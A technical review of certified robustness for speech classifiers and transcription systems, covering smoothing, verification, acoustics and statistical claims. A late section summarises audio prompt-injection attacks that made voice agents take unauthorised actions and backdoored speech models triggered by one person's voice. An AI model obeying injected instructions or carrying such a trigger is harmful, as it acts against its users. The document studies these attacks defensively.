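The audio results are in an appendix to the final version of the paper, retitled *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*. The task was to identify which of 30 words was spoken in each one-second clip from Speech Commands. The program converted each clip to MFCCs, a compressed form of log-mel features, and passed them as an image to ResNet-50, a standard image network. Fischer and colleagues had trained the network with random noise.

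For DistSPT, they used σ = 3 dB, 150 random volumes and 400 noisy copies at each volume. That required 60,000 runs of the network per recording, which took 26.8 seconds on average. Without smoothing, the network classified 93 of 100 test recordings correctly.

| Volume change | Certified, of all 100 | As a share of the 93 |
|---|---|---|
| ±1 dB | 92 | 99% |
| ±2 dB | 89 | 96% |
| ±3 dB | 83 | 89% |
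| ±4 dB | 69 | 74% |

The paper converts these radii to "±1.12, ±1.26, ±1.41 and ±1.58 dB", but those numbers are amplitude factors. For example, a gain of 3 dB multiplies the samples by 1.41. The radii were already in decibels, so the result is better than the paper's summary suggests.

The last row, for ±4 dB, is less well supported than the others. Fischer and colleagues estimated the rounding error for an attacker limited to ±3 dB, so the proof doesn't cover ±4 dB. In their image experiments, they reduced such radii to the attacker's range. The row does show that the votes for all 69 recordings were unanimous, because with 150 volumes and the allowance for rounding, a unanimous vote certifies only about 4.1 dB, and one differing vote reduces that to about 3.8 dB. A larger σ or more volumes would probably have extended the range for these recordings.

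A more serious weakness is the error bound, *E* = 0.005 on a scale where the loudest possible sample is 1. Only about 75% of recordings had errors below *E* for at least 95% of the random volumes. If all the other recordings were among the 83 certified at ±3 dB, about 58 certificates would remain. The stated 99% confidence also includes an allowance for errors in estimating *E* that Fischer and colleagues assumed rather than computed.

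Clipping is a likelier cause of the broken bound than rounding. For a one-second clip, the rounding errors typically add up to a length of 0.002 to 0.003, well below 0.005. Clipping happens when a gain pushes a sample past the largest value the file can store, and the sample stays at that value. If the program then turns the volume up further, the result is unaffected because the sample would have ended at the limit anyway, but if it turns the volume down, the flattened peaks come down too and the result no longer matches a single gain applied to the original. An attacker allowed +3 dB can cause this in any recording whose peak is above 71% of full scale.

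The test of IndivSPT supports the same conclusion. With gains of up to 1.05 dB, the computed error bound was at most 0.0055 for 92 of 100 altered recordings. It was far larger for the other eight, in which Fischer and colleagues found many clipped samples. They did not report how many recordings IndivSPT could certify.

### Trying every volume

Enumeration looks slow but possible for volume changes in short clips of 16-bit audio, although Fischer and colleagues say it does not scale to volume changes in 16-bit audio generally. As the gain rises, the stored file changes only when a sample crosses from one integer to the next. A sample of size 1,000 crosses about 705 integers between −3 and +3 dB. If that is the average size in a one-second clip, the whole range produces about 11 million different files, compared with 3^16,000 if each sample could change independently by up to one quantisation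 step.

Running the network on all of them would take about an hour and a half per word at the speed of the ResNet-50 experiment. The result would be deterministic, account for rounding and clipping exactly, and apply to the original network rather than a smoothed one. This method is too slow for routine use, but it would be a good way to check a faster one on a few recordings.

### A straight line through the features

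Log-mel features make the problem much simpler. Write *k* = 10^(β/20) for the gain factor and follow it through the four stages of the preprocessing. The first matrix turns *k·x* into *k·a*. Squaring gives *k²·b*, and the second matrix gives *k²·c*. The logarithm then turns the factor into a sum:

*ln(k²·c) = ln c + 2·ln k = ln c + (ln 10 / 10)·β ≈ ln c + 0.23·β.*

If nothing clips and the program has no floor inside the logarithm, a gain of β decibels adds 0.23·β to every feature in every frame. At β = 6 the energy in each band grows by a factor of 3.98 and each feature rises by 1.38. For a limit of ±6 dB, the perturbation region in feature space is

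*all z + s·(1, 1, …, 1) with −1.38 ≤ s ≤ 1.38,*

which is a straight line segment with the clean recording in the middle. (It is the special case of the filters studied by Dettmer and colleagues in which every band has the same factor.) MFCCs simplify it further. They are weighted sums of the log-mel features in a frame, and in all but the first the weights add up to zero, so a gain changes only the first coefficient. A system that discards that coefficient ignores volume altogether.

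A verifier has to use the fact that the features move together. If it gave each feature its own interval of ±1.38, the region would include sounds with one band 6 dB louder and its neighbour 6 dB quieter. That is no longer a volume change, and the result might well be a different word. The verifier can keep the features tied together by writing them all as exact linear functions of one unknown, *s*.

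With one unknown, splitting also becomes practical. A verifier can cut the segment into 100 pieces and prove each separately. The gap between the linear bounds on a smooth curve shrinks with the square of the interval's width, so on pieces a hundredth as long, the gaps are about a ten-thousandth as large. Single-plane PROVER needed about 18 seconds for a spoken command, assuming its published times are in seconds, so 100 pieces would take about half an hour. Splitting a box is impractical because halving the interval of each feature in a clip with 4,000 features would produce 2^4,000 smaller boxes.

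For ReLU networks, even the approximation is unnecessary. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) describes ExactLine, an algorithm that follows a line segment through a network layer by layer. Weighted sums keep the segment straight, but a ReLU can bend it where the unit's input crosses zero, so the algorithm cuts the segment there. Every label's score is then linear on each piece, so if the true label scores highest at both ends of a piece, it scores highest everywhere in between. Checking the endpoints of every piece is therefore enough to determine whether the true label scores highest along the whole segment.

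For a fixed number of layers, the number of pieces grows at most polynomially with layer width, and Sotoudeh and Thakur report that the algorithm often takes seconds on networks with more than 60,000 units. They did not test it on audio. In an aircraft collision-avoidance network, the algorithm found a stretch of "strong left" advice that their sampled points had missed inside a "weak left" region. Testing at every tenth of a decibel could similarly miss a narrow range of volumes that cause errors.

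ExactLine does not handle LSTMs, because their sigmoids and tanhs turn the line segment into a curve rather than a series of connected straight pieces. For LSTMs, the obvious method is still to split the segment and bound the network's output on each part.

### Making the question disappear

A system can also normalise the volume before the recording reaches the network. If it divides each recording by its own peak or RMS value, the factor *k* appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels. Subtracting the recording's average from the log-mel features has the same effect, because a volume change shifts the features and their average by the same 0.23·β. The network then receives identical input at every volume, so the certificate holds for any network. A high certified fraction for gain is therefore no achievement for a system that normalises first, and a paper that reports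 one needs to state whether its system does.

Normalisation also has drawbacks. If the audio is divided by its peak, a click with four times the peak amplitude of the speech makes the speech 12 dB quieter. A keyword spotter that runs continuously has to estimate the level from past sound, because the rest of the word hasn't arrived yet, so normalisation cancels a volume change exactly only if the estimate has already adjusted to the new volume.

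### Clipping, floors and background noise

Clipping also prevents the cancellation, because it changes the shape of the waveform. A recording that peaks at 8,192 has 12 dB of room before it reaches the 16-bit limit, while one that peaks near full scale has almost none. Clipping flattens the peaks, which spreads energy into other frequencies, so the features no longer rise together. The region is still a path with one parameter. Before rounding, each sample grows in proportion to *k* until it reaches the limit and then stays there, so if 500 samples clip, the path through waveform space consists of at most 501 straight pieces. A verifier could handle the pieces one at a time, but it would have to start from the waveform and bound the square and the logarithm again.

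Another method comes from *TSS*, by Li, Weber and colleagues, which certifies image classifiers against changes of contrast. These multiply every pixel by one factor, the same operation as gain. For transformations such as rotations, where two in a row don't exactly equal a single one, *TSS* certifies a finite set of settings against additive noise, then proves that every setting in between lies within the certified radius of one of them. This would work for clipped audio, since clipping two recordings never moves them further apart. With a certified radius 66 dB below the recording, about the median in Park and colleagues' test with the loudest random noise, around 700 volumes would cover ±3 dB. At 10,000 noisy copies each, that is seven million runs of the network. Any radius not needed to cover the gaps between volumes would also cover some noise added after the volume change.

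A floor inside the logarithm bends the segment without breaking it. If the program adds a constant *N* to a band's energy *c*, the feature rises by

*ln((k²·c + N) / (c + N))*

instead of 0.23·β. At β = 6 this is 1.37 for a band with 100 times the energy of the floor, 0.91 for a band level with it, and 0.03 for a band with a hundredth of it. As a function of *s*, the feature curves upwards, so a chord bounds it from above and a tangent from below, as with the square.

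Steady background noise has nearly the same effect when only the speech gets louder. If someone raises their voice while a fan runs, the fan's energy acts as *N*. Strong vowels shift by almost the full amount, while soft consonants near the level of the fan hardly shift. Normalising the recording no longer cancels the change, because no single factor turns one recording into the other. A certificate for gain covers changing the volume of a finished recording, which scales speech and fan noise together, but it does not cover this case.

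## Certifying transcripts rather than single words

The certificates described so far apply to networks that pick one label from a known list. A transcription system can output a sentence of any length, so there is no short list of alternatives for a proof to rule out. Most systems also search among candidate sentences, so the output depends on comparisons between whole sequences. A wrong letter may be harmless or may reverse a command, so we have to decide which changes count as failures before attempting a proof.

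### What should stay the same

Let *T(x′)* be the transcript of an altered recording *x′*. Each property below has to hold for every *x′* in the perturbation region *S(x)*.

| Property | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text | *T(x′) = T(x)* | "turn off the heating" may not become "turn of the heating" |
| Low word error rate | *WER(T(x′), s) < k* for a reference sentence *s* | with *k* = 0.3, one of the four words may be wrong |
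| No forbidden phrase | no phrase from a list *P* occurs in *T(x′)* | a song never produces "unlock the door" |
| Same command | *C(T(x′)) = C(T(x))*, where the program *C* turns text into an action | "turn off the heating" may become "turn the heating off" |

The word error rate (WER) is the smallest number of word substitutions, deletions and insertions that turn the reference transcript into the system's transcript, divided by the number of words in the reference. It does not measure how much an error changes the meaning. Both "turn of the heating" and "turn on the heating" have a WER of 25% against the reference "turn off the heating", so a threshold that allows the harmless error also allows the dangerous one.

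The forbidden-phrase property has the opposite weakness, because an empty transcript satisfies it. *Whisper Smarter, not Harder* (Wong and Shen, 2025) describes an attack that causes this kind of failure in Whisper, OpenAI's transcription model. Whisper writes its transcript piece by piece and stops when it produces an end marker. A short sound, crafted once and reusable on many recordings, can make it produce that marker too early.

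One way to certify a decision based on a transcript is to prove first that the transcript stays within a few edits of a reference, then that those edits cannot change the decision. *AdaptDel* (2025) provides certificates of the second type, which guarantee that a text classifier keeps its answer under up to *r* edits. The two proofs fit together if they count edits in the same units and *r* is at least the number of edits the first proof allows. This could work for judging whether a long recording contains abuse, but not for proving the same-command property for short commands. "Turn off the heating" and "turn on the heating" differ by one word, so no classifier that gets both right can keep its answer under every one-word edit to either.

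### Voting on noisy transcripts

Randomised smoothing does not need a list of competing transcripts. If more than half of the noisy copies of a recording give exactly the same transcript, that transcript is more common than any other. But long sentences rarely produce such a majority. As a rough illustration, suppose each word is wrong in 11% of copies, independently of the others. A four-word command is then transcribed perfectly in 63% of copies, but a 20-word sentence in only 10%.

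Olivier and Raj (2021) adapted smoothing to transcription in *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition*. With random noise 15 dB below the speech, 100 noisy copies of a recording typically gave 100 different transcripts, even with their most stable models. They therefore voted on words instead of sentences, using ROVER, a procedure that the US standards institute NIST introduced in 1997 to combine the outputs of several recognisers.

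ROVER starts with one transcript and aligns the others to it one at a time, using when each word was spoken and the set of substitutions, insertions and deletions with the lowest total penalty. It then picks the most frequent word at each position. Given "turn of the heating", "turn off a heating" and "turn off the eating", a vote on whole sentences ties, but ROVER returns "turn off the heating", which none of the copies produced.

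Olivier and Raj tested two recognisers, the recurrent network DeepSpeech2 and a transformer, on LibriSpeech, a collection of read audiobooks. They tried to cope with the added noise in two ways, by training DeepSpeech2 on noisy speech for one more pass through the data and by filtering out the noise before transcription. The table gives the WER on unattacked recordings.

| System | σ = 0.01 | σ = 0.02 |
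|---|---|---|
| DeepSpeech2, one noisy copy | 27% | 63% |
| DeepSpeech2, majority of 100 whole transcripts | 27% | 69% |
| DeepSpeech2, ROVER with 16 copies | 20% | 50% |
| DeepSpeech2 trained on noise, one copy | 11% | 16% |
| DeepSpeech2 trained on noise, ROVER with 16 copies | 9% | 12% |
| Transformer, one noisy copy | 12% | 35% |
| Transformer with filter, ROVER with 16 copies | 8.1% | 15% |

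Without added noise, the WER was 9.7% for DeepSpeech2 and 5.7% for the transformer. Training on noise helped DeepSpeech2 much more than voting did. Going from 16 to 32 copies gave no further improvement. ROVER's running time grows faster than the number of copies, so using more than about 50 is impractical.

The paper gives σ as 0.1 and 0.2 in its description of the set-up, but as 0.01 and 0.02 in its results. The smaller values are more plausible because Olivier and Raj state an SNR of 10 to 14 dB for the weaker noise. At σ = 0.01, that implies speech with an RMS value of 0.03 to 0.05, which is a normal recording level.

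### Tests against attacks

Most of Olivier and Raj's evidence comes from attacks rather than proofs. They attacked DeepSpeech2 on the first 100 test recordings, with full knowledge of the defence. The untargeted attack adds noise at a fixed SNR to garble the transcript. The targeted attack can use noise as loud as necessary to produce one of three chosen sentences, so a better defence forces the SNR lower.

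Random noise can make a defence look stronger than it is, because it obscures which changes to the recording would help the attacker. Olivier and Raj countered this by averaging over 16 noisy copies at each step of the attack. At an SNR of 35 dB, this raised the WER of one defended system from 29% to 34%.

| System | No attack | Untargeted, 35 dB | Untargeted, 25 dB | Untargeted, 20 dB | SNR of targeted attack |
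|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 8% | 63% | 100% | 100% | 27 dB |
| Trained on noise, ROVER, σ = 0.01 | 9% | 31% | 59% | 81% | 14 dB |
| Trained on noise, ROVER, σ = 0.02 | 14% | 34% | 60% | 77% | 8 dB |
| Filter, ROVER, σ = 0.02 | 36% | 40% | 56% | 71% | 5 dB |

The defences force a targeted attacker to use noise 13 to 22 dB louder, which is easy to hear. They do much less against an attacker who only wants to disrupt the transcript. At an SNR of 25 dB, the untargeted attack raises the WER of every defended system in the table to more than 50%. Olivier and Raj consider noise hard to hear above an SNR of about 20 to 25 dB, so their description of their strongest defence as robust to all attacks that use inaudible noise fits only the targeted results.

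Voting with ROVER also adds little resistance to attacks. With σ = 0.02 and training on noise, transcribing a single noisy copy gave a WER of 35% at 35 dB and 77% at 20 dB, almost the same as with ROVER, and the targeted attack again needed 8 dB. ROVER mainly improves the transcripts of ordinary recordings.

### Turning a transcript into a yes-or-no question

Olivier and Raj's proof uses a yes-or-no question rather than ROVER's vote. They choose a reference sentence *s* and a threshold *k*, and ask whether the transcript of each noisy copy has a WER below *k* measured against *s*. The recogniser and the question together form a classifier with two labels, so the smoothing theorem applies. If "yes" has a probability of at least *p*, it remains the more likely answer within the usual radius, *R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p)*.

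If the reference is "turn off the heating" and *k* = 0.3, one word may be wrong. If 9,200 of 10,000 noisy copies meet this condition, *p* is at least 0.911 at 99.9% confidence, so *R* is about 1.35σ, or 0.0135 for σ = 0.01. For a two-second recording at 16 kHz with an RMS value of 0.05, this radius corresponds to an SNR of 56 dB. The guarantee would therefore cover only noise at least 21 dB quieter than the weakest attack in the table above.

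Allowing some errors matters most for long sentences. In the earlier illustration, only 10% of copies of a 20-word sentence are perfect, but 94% have at most four wrong words. Plain voting cannot certify this sentence, but a threshold of *k* = 0.25 would give it a certified radius of about 1.55σ.

Olivier and Raj never computed such a certificate. They write that it would take tens of thousands of runs per sentence, which was infeasible on their hardware. The 16 copies they used for voting would not be enough, because even if all 16 met the condition, the radius could be at most 0.38σ at 99.9% confidence. Shamsaie and Modarressi nevertheless cite the work as having certified transcripts.

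Computing time is less of an obstacle now. Ten thousand copies of a two-second command are about five and a half hours of audio, which a recogniser running 100 times faster than real time would transcribe in a little over three minutes. ROVER's slowness doesn't matter here because the proof only requires counting the transcripts that meet the condition.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The theorem guarantees only that a single noisy copy of the altered recording will probably give a transcript close to *s*. Olivier and Raj word one of their results as if the guarantee also applied to ROVER's combined transcript, but it does not.

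Suppose the reference is "turn off the heating" and we transcribe 100 noisy copies. Of the transcripts, 52 have exactly one wrong word, with 13 errors at each of the four positions, and the other 48 read "open my garage door". Most transcripts are within one word of the reference, as the theorem guarantees. But at each position the correct word gets 39 votes and the word from "open my garage door" gets 48, so ROVER returns that sentence instead.

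*Center Smoothing* (Kumar and Goldstein, 2021) closes this gap by returning the output with the smallest median distance to all the others. In the example, this is one of the 52 transcripts with a single error, because more than half of the transcripts are within two words of it, while "Open my garage door" is four words away from more than half of them.

Center smoothing also bounds how far an attacker can move the output. If a large enough share of the noisy outputs lies within a distance *r* of the chosen one, the output for any altered recording in the region is at most *3r* away. If the attacker's noise can be as long as σ, the required share is somewhat above 84%. The distance must be the same in both directions, and going through a third sentence must never make it shorter. The number of word edits meets both conditions, but WER does not, because it divides by the length of whichever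 sentence is the reference.

A bound of *3r* is weak for short commands. If *r* is one word, it allows three edits, which can replace most of a four-word command, but if *r* is zero, it guarantees that the text stays identical. Kumar and Goldstein tested the method on images and sets rather than speech, and Olivier and Raj leave open whether it would give better bounds for transcripts.

### Asking about the command directly

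The theorem works for any yes-or-no question about the transcript, including questions that don't involve WER. For a voice assistant, the question could be whether the transcript triggers the command "heating off". The assistant would transcribe many noisy copies, convert each transcript into a command and act on the majority. This is ordinary smoothing over a fixed list of commands, and it avoids both the problem with ROVER and the confusion between "on" and "off".

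For a forbidden phrase, the assistant can also demand more than a simple majority. Suppose it unlocks a door only if a share *τ* of the noisy copies contains "unlock the door", and the certification run shows that the phrase occurs in at most a share *q* of the copies of some song. No noise shorter than

*σ·(Φ⁻¹(τ) − Φ⁻¹(q))*

can raise the share to *τ*. If none of 10,000 copies contains the phrase, the radius is 3.20σ for a simple majority and 4.48σ for *τ* = 0.9. The stricter rule covers noise 3 dB louder, at the cost of rejecting more genuine requests. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) uses the same construction for text generators, with a separate judge that marks each output as safe or unsafe.

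Shamsaie and Modarressi's work on spoken dialogue comes closest to a test of this idea on a large speech model. They take 1,000 samples per decision on a system with seven billion parameters, which shows that this much sampling is possible at that scale. They certify only which of nine categories of intent a reply belongs to.

Their certificate covers changes to the compressed audio. To convert it to a noise level in the original recording, they estimated how much compression can magnify a change and used a value that 95% of the sampled recordings stayed below. Because the other 5% exceeded that value, the converted noise level is an estimate and not part of the guarantee.

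### Why worst-case verifiers do not reach transcription

No known worst-case verifier covers a full transcription system. The proofs by Ryou and colleagues concern networks that output one word. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) reports that Whisper remains highly vulnerable to adversarial noise, so a proof that covered its full transcripts would be useful.

If the decoder is greedy, meaning that it always picks the most likely next token (a word or part of a word), a verifier can check the original transcript one token at a time. It first proves that the first token is the most likely for every recording in the region, then that the second is the most likely given the first, and so on up to the end marker. Whisper has about 50,000 tokens, so a ten-token command plus its end marker needs roughly 550,000 comparisons. That is a lot, but far fewer than the number of possible sentences, so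 the number of sentences is not necessarily the main obstacle.

For a system like DeepSpeech, which picks a symbol for each frame, proving that every frame keeps its symbol is also sufficient to certify the transcript. With 28 symbols and 50 frames per second, that takes 1,350 comparisons per second of speech. This condition is stricter than necessary, because the decoder merges repeated letters and then drops blanks. "c c blank a t" and "c blank blank a t" both become "cat", so a proof can fail because of a change that doesn't affect the transcript.

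The token-by-token argument fails under beam search. *Beyond WER* (2025) describes how Whisper keeps several partial transcripts, extends each one and discards all but the most probable. The most probable token at one step may therefore not appear in the final transcript. For example, if the first token has a probability of 0.6 and its best continuation 0.5, the pair scores 0.30. Another first token with a probability of 0.4 and a continuation of 0.9 scores 0.36, so that pair ranks higher. A verifier has to compare whole token sequences, and the sequences that survive may differ from one recording in the region to another.

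Whisper's fallback procedure can also make it produce different transcripts of the same recording. According to *From Text Metrics to Model Internals* (2026), Whisper starts with five candidates and switches to random sampling if its confidence measures are poor. A deterministic certificate would have to prove that this switch never happens, or apply to a version of Whisper without the fallback.

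If a property tolerates errors, the verifier has more branches to check. Once noise can change one token, the verifier has to follow both versions of the sentence, because each token affects all the later ones. The two versions may also differ in length.

The next obstacle is attention, which multiplies a "query" from one position by a "key" from another. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) proves that finding the exact worst case for a single attention unit is NP-hard when the query can vary within a box, even with only two tokens. When the query is fixed, the exact worst case can be found in polynomial time. Whisper's encoder, which reads the audio, is the hard case because every query depends on the recording. In the decoder, which writes the text, only the first layer's queries to the audio are fixed once the earlier tokens are known.

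Hardness of the exact problem does not rule out useful approximate bounds. The lower plane for a product *x·y* given earlier has a counterpart that is exact along the other two edges of the rectangle:

*x·y ≥ u_y·x + u_x·y − u_x·u_y,*

where *u_x* and *u_y* are the upper limits. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, combine the two planes and tune the combination for each proof, much as PROVER does for its gate products. They improved precision on most of their 1,400 tasks, but these involved small sentiment classifiers that read text and do not generate any. They describe transformer verification as still "at a very early stage".

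*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) aims at larger language models, up to the scale of GPT-2, using shapes that can represent products exactly. The products stay exact only if the network does not normalise its values just before attention, but GPT-2 and Whisper both do.

Public benchmarks show how far general-purpose verifiers are from Whisper. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) includes two image transformers with two or three layers and three attention heads each. The team that proposed them shrank them to make verification feasible and replaced the usual normalisation with a simpler kind. The competition also includes an image network with 138 million parameters, more than three times as many as the smallest Whisper model, but it consists of convolutions, ReLUs and pooling.

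The number of products is therefore a better measure of difficulty than the number of parameters. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022) reports a WER of 6.7% on clean LibriSpeech recordings for the smallest Whisper model, which pads every recording to 30 seconds and represents it as 1,500 positions. Even this model needs about 3.5 billion products of changing quantities to compare every pair of positions in the 24 attention heads that process audio, while the spoken-digit network that PROVER certified has about 2,800.

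## What a certificate covers when a command is spoken aloud

All the certificates described so far apply to the stored list of samples that reaches the classifier, but usually not to the sound that left the speaker's mouth. When someone says "stop" to a device, the sound passes through the room, a microphone and several programs before it becomes that list, and most of them change it by far more than the certified noise.

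### From the mouth to the samples

In a room, speech reaches the microphone directly and again after bouncing off the walls. If one wall returns a copy at half the amplitude, that echo acts as added noise at a relative level of −6 dB. Its amplitude would have to be 5,000 times smaller to fit inside a box at −80 dB.

Distance also changes the mix of sounds that reaches the microphone. Moving from one metre to four metres away lowers the direct sound by about 12 dB, while the echo and the background noise stay roughly as loud. This change isn't covered by certificates for gain, which apply only when the whole recording gets louder or quieter by the same amount.

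Timing matters even more than one might expect. Sound travels about 2 cm in the time between two samples at 16 kHz, so a small step backwards delays the whole recording by one sample. For a pure tone of frequency *f*, a delay of *τ* seconds produces a difference with a peak of

*2·sin(πfτ)* times the tone's own peak.

The table compares several ordinary changes with the noise levels that PROVER certified.

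| Change to the recording | Relative level of the difference |
|---|---|
| One echo at half the amplitude | −6 dB |
| Delay of one sample, 1,000 Hz tone | −8 dB |
| Volume 1 dB higher | −18 dB |
| Delay of one sample, 200 Hz tone | −22 dB |
| Hiss of a small microphone | about −33 dB |
| Certified for 70% of correctly classified digits | −80 dB |
| Certified for 46% of correctly classified commands | −100 dB |

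A delayed 200 Hz tone stays inside the −80 dB box only if the delay is shorter than 80 billionths of a second, which corresponds to moving the microphone by less than 0.03 mm. Small changes in speaking rate also exceed the bound. If a recording plays 1% slower, a 200 Hz vowel is half a cycle late after a quarter of a second, and the difference from the original is then twice as large as the vowel.

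The figure for hiss assumes speech that peaks at 75 dB sound pressure level and a microphone whose own noise is equivalent to 30 dB. With that much microphone noise, two recordings of the same sound differ by more than any of these certificates allow.

The proofs don't extend to these changes, but the classifier may still handle them. Log-mel features discard most phase information, so a delay of one sample hardly changes them, and networks can learn to cope with echo. Randomised smoothing also provides direct evidence that the classifier can handle steady hiss. At the loudest setting Park and colleagues tried, the random noise was only 34 dB below the speech, and the vote was still unanimous for many clips.

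### Inside the device

*Automatic gain control* turns quiet speech up and loud speech down. If it applies one factor to the whole word, the noise keeps the same level relative to the speech, but noise that enters before the control can also change the factor. If the control divides each recording by its peak, noise at −80 dB changes the peak by at most one part in 10,000, which moves each sample by at most about another ε. A proof at −74 dB after the control therefore covers noise at −80 dB before it. Most real controls adjust the gain continuously, so the effect of noise also depends on what came before the word.

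*Compression* occurs when a device sends audio over a wireless link or to a server. It coarsely rounds sounds that are masked by louder ones, and the rounding errors are usually much louder than the certified noise. A certificate for the decompressed recording covers noise added after decompression. It doesn't cover noise added before compression, because a tiny change can push a value across a rounding boundary and alter the output by a whole rounding step.

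*Wake-word detection* typically uses a separate small network, which starts the command classifier when it detects the trigger phrase. A certificate for the classifier does not cover this network. If each network has a certificate for 90% of recordings, between 80% and 90% of recordings are certified for both. The detector may also set where the clip begins, so noise that doesn't prevent detection can still shift that starting point. Systems without a wake word have the same problem. *Safety Aspects of Supporting Apron Controllers with Automatic Speech Recognition and Understanding* describes a system for controllers who direct aircraft on the ground. The system splits the audio stream by detecting individual transmissions, and those boundaries determine what the recogniser receives.

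A *sliding window* then selects, for example, the latest second of sound several times per second. A half-second word fits inside a one-second window at 8,001 whole-sample positions. Running the network on all of them would show exactly how timing affects its output for that recording. This would take less than four seconds at the speed of Fischer and colleagues' volume experiment. Proving robustness to noise at every position would take about 40 hours at 18 seconds per proof.

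Many devices also act only if the winning score passes a threshold. An ordinary certificate shows that "stop" keeps the highest score, but not that its probability stays above, say, 80%. PROVER's bounds can prove this too. If *m_i* is the proven lower bound on the margin over label *i*, and the network turns scores into probabilities with a softmax, the probability of the true label is at least

*1 / (1 + Σ e^(−m_i)).*

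With 34 wrong labels, a margin of 4.9 over each of them is enough to guarantee 80%.

Proving that noise cannot cause false alarms requires checking windows that contain no command. At ten windows per second, an hour of sound contains 36,000 windows, which would take 180 hours to check at 18 seconds each. The amplitude bound would also have to stay fixed across the stream, because a bound based on each window's peak would shrink during every pause.

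The certificate applies in full to the classifier, as long as the device uses the weights and arithmetic that the proof covers. It also covers the device's action if that action depends only on the classifier's label. If the device also checks who is speaking or passes a transcript to a language model, those parts need their own guarantees.

### Measured effects of distance and rooms

Treble Technologies' *ASR leaderboard* is a public benchmark of how well transcription systems work across a room. It measures word error rate on speech from a close microphone, then on speech with echo, distance, background noise and moving talkers. According to *FFASR Leaderboard*, a set of notes on the benchmark, the test places 2,000 echo-free speech samples in 14 simulated rooms of 20 to 470 cubic metres. The three noise conditions have signal-to-noise ratios above 14 dB, from 8 to 12 dB, and below 6 dB.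 In the noisiest condition, the error rate is consistently several times higher than for the same speech close to the microphone.

Park and colleagues' loudest setting gave a median certificate at an SNR of 66 dB. The benchmark's mildest noise condition includes noise at an SNR of 14 dB, which has about 400 times the amplitude.

Real recordings show an increase of similar size. In *Beyond the Lab*, Pind (2026) reports a comparison by George Saon of IBM Research on AMI, a collection of recorded meetings. The word error rate was about 2.5 to 4 times as high with distant microphones as with close microphones recording the same speech, depending on the model. Pind runs Treble Technologies, which has a commercial interest in the problem because it sells acoustic simulation, but this comparison does not depend on the company's simulations. Distant microphones also pick up more of the other people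 in the room, so echo is probably not the only cause.

*Single- and Multi-Channel Speech Enhancement and Separation for Far-Field Conversation Recognition* (2025) reports a larger contrast, with error rates above 35% for meetings and below 3% for clean speech. That gap reflects both the effect of the room and differences in how people talk. All these figures are for transcription, and a classifier with a short list of words may be less affected. Still, for a device across the room, ordinary acoustics probably cause many more errors than noise at −80 dB.

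### Loud sounds, hidden instructions and tampered models

Someone trying to control a device does not have to keep the added sound small. A television can play the word "stop" at full volume, and a classifier that recognises it is working correctly. Some attacks use ultrasound, which people can't hear but which leaves a strong signal in the recording. A certificate for small additive noise covers neither kind of sound, so devices need other protections, such as checking who is speaking or asking for confirmation.

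In *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) attacked 13 models that process sound and language together. They used audio altered in a way designed to escape users' notice, and made the models follow an attacker's instructions with average success rates between 79% and 96%. The attack also made commercial voice agents from Mistral AI and Microsoft carry out unauthorised actions. Chen and colleagues reported the problem to both companies.

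The alterations resemble natural room echo, so a tight limit on peak noise describes them poorly. The models also produce open-ended responses, which existing worst-case verifiers for speech cannot handle. But these attacks are in one respect closer to the setting of a certificate than a command spoken in a room is, because the altered audio can reach the model as an uploaded file, without passing through air or a microphone.

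A certificate also assumes that the network is trustworthy. Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026), in *You Are the Trigger*, tampered with speech models so that they malfunctioned when one chosen person spoke. With the actor Judi Dench as the target, Whisper-medium produced the attacker's text for an average of 90.2% of her unseen recordings, and for 1.7% of other people's recordings in one test set. For NVIDIA's Parakeet, the figures were 97.0% and 0%. The attack was less reliable for the other four targets, succeeding between half and two thirds of the time according to Help Net Security's *Say a few words, and a rigged AI asks for $5,000*.

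Krčo and colleagues worked with transcription models and larger audio models, not certified keyword spotters. If a certified keyword spotter had the same fault, its certificates for recordings of everyone except the target could still all be true. Testing the target's recordings would expose the fault only if the certificate also required the label to be correct.

Ordinary tests may give more warning. On one set of recordings, the tampered Whisper model had a word error rate of 13.24%, versus 6.69% for the original. Retraining on clean speech removed the fault from Whisper almost completely, but much of it survived in one of the larger audio models. If a voice agent can move money, Help Net Security recommends confirming the payment through another channel, which would also help against noise attacks.

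### Certifying a command as it arrives

A certificate rules out one kind of failure completely, even under attacks that nobody has invented yet. This is most useful when an attacker can alter a digital file or stream but must keep the changes small.

A robustness proof for one recording of a spoken command does not extend to another person saying the same command. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), whose second part covers formal methods, describes this as a drawback of local robustness properties, which are defined around a single test input.

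A device could run the proof on each command as it arrives, without needing the clean recording. Suppose *x* is the clean recording, *x′* is the one the device receives, and an attacker has changed no sample by more than ε. If the proof shows that every recording within ε of *x′* gets the same label, then *x* gets that label too, because *x* is within ε of *x′*. The noise therefore hasn't changed the answer. The same argument works for a ball certified by randomised smoothing.

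Requiring a proof before acting could suit a command such as "unlock the door", where a short delay is acceptable and refusing is usually safer than acting. It would not suit "stop", because a machine that waited 18 seconds for a proof, or ignored the command when the proof failed, would be dangerous. If PROVER can certify only 46% of correctly classified commands at the chosen noise level, the device would also reject the other 54%.

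### What 46 out of 100 says about the next recording

A certified fraction can also support a statistical claim about untested recordings. Ryou and colleagues certified 46 of 100 correctly classified recordings from Speech Commands at −100 dB. If those 100 were a random sample, the exact 95% confidence interval for all correctly classified recordings would be 36% to 56%. If the network's accuracy were also exactly 80%, the interval for all recordings, including misclassified ones, would be 29% to 45%.

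With 95% confidence, using a one-sided bound, at least 37% of correctly classified recordings are certifiable, so noise at or below −100 dB can change the label of at most 63% of them. The actual share may be close to zero, because undecided recordings may still be safe.

Narrowing the estimate's interval to about five percentage points either way takes roughly 380 recordings, and narrowing it to one point takes about 9,500. At 18 seconds each, 9,500 proofs would take two days on one machine. To show with 95% confidence that at least 99% of future recordings are certifiable, all of the first 299 recordings tested would have to pass, or all of the first 2,995 for 99.9%.

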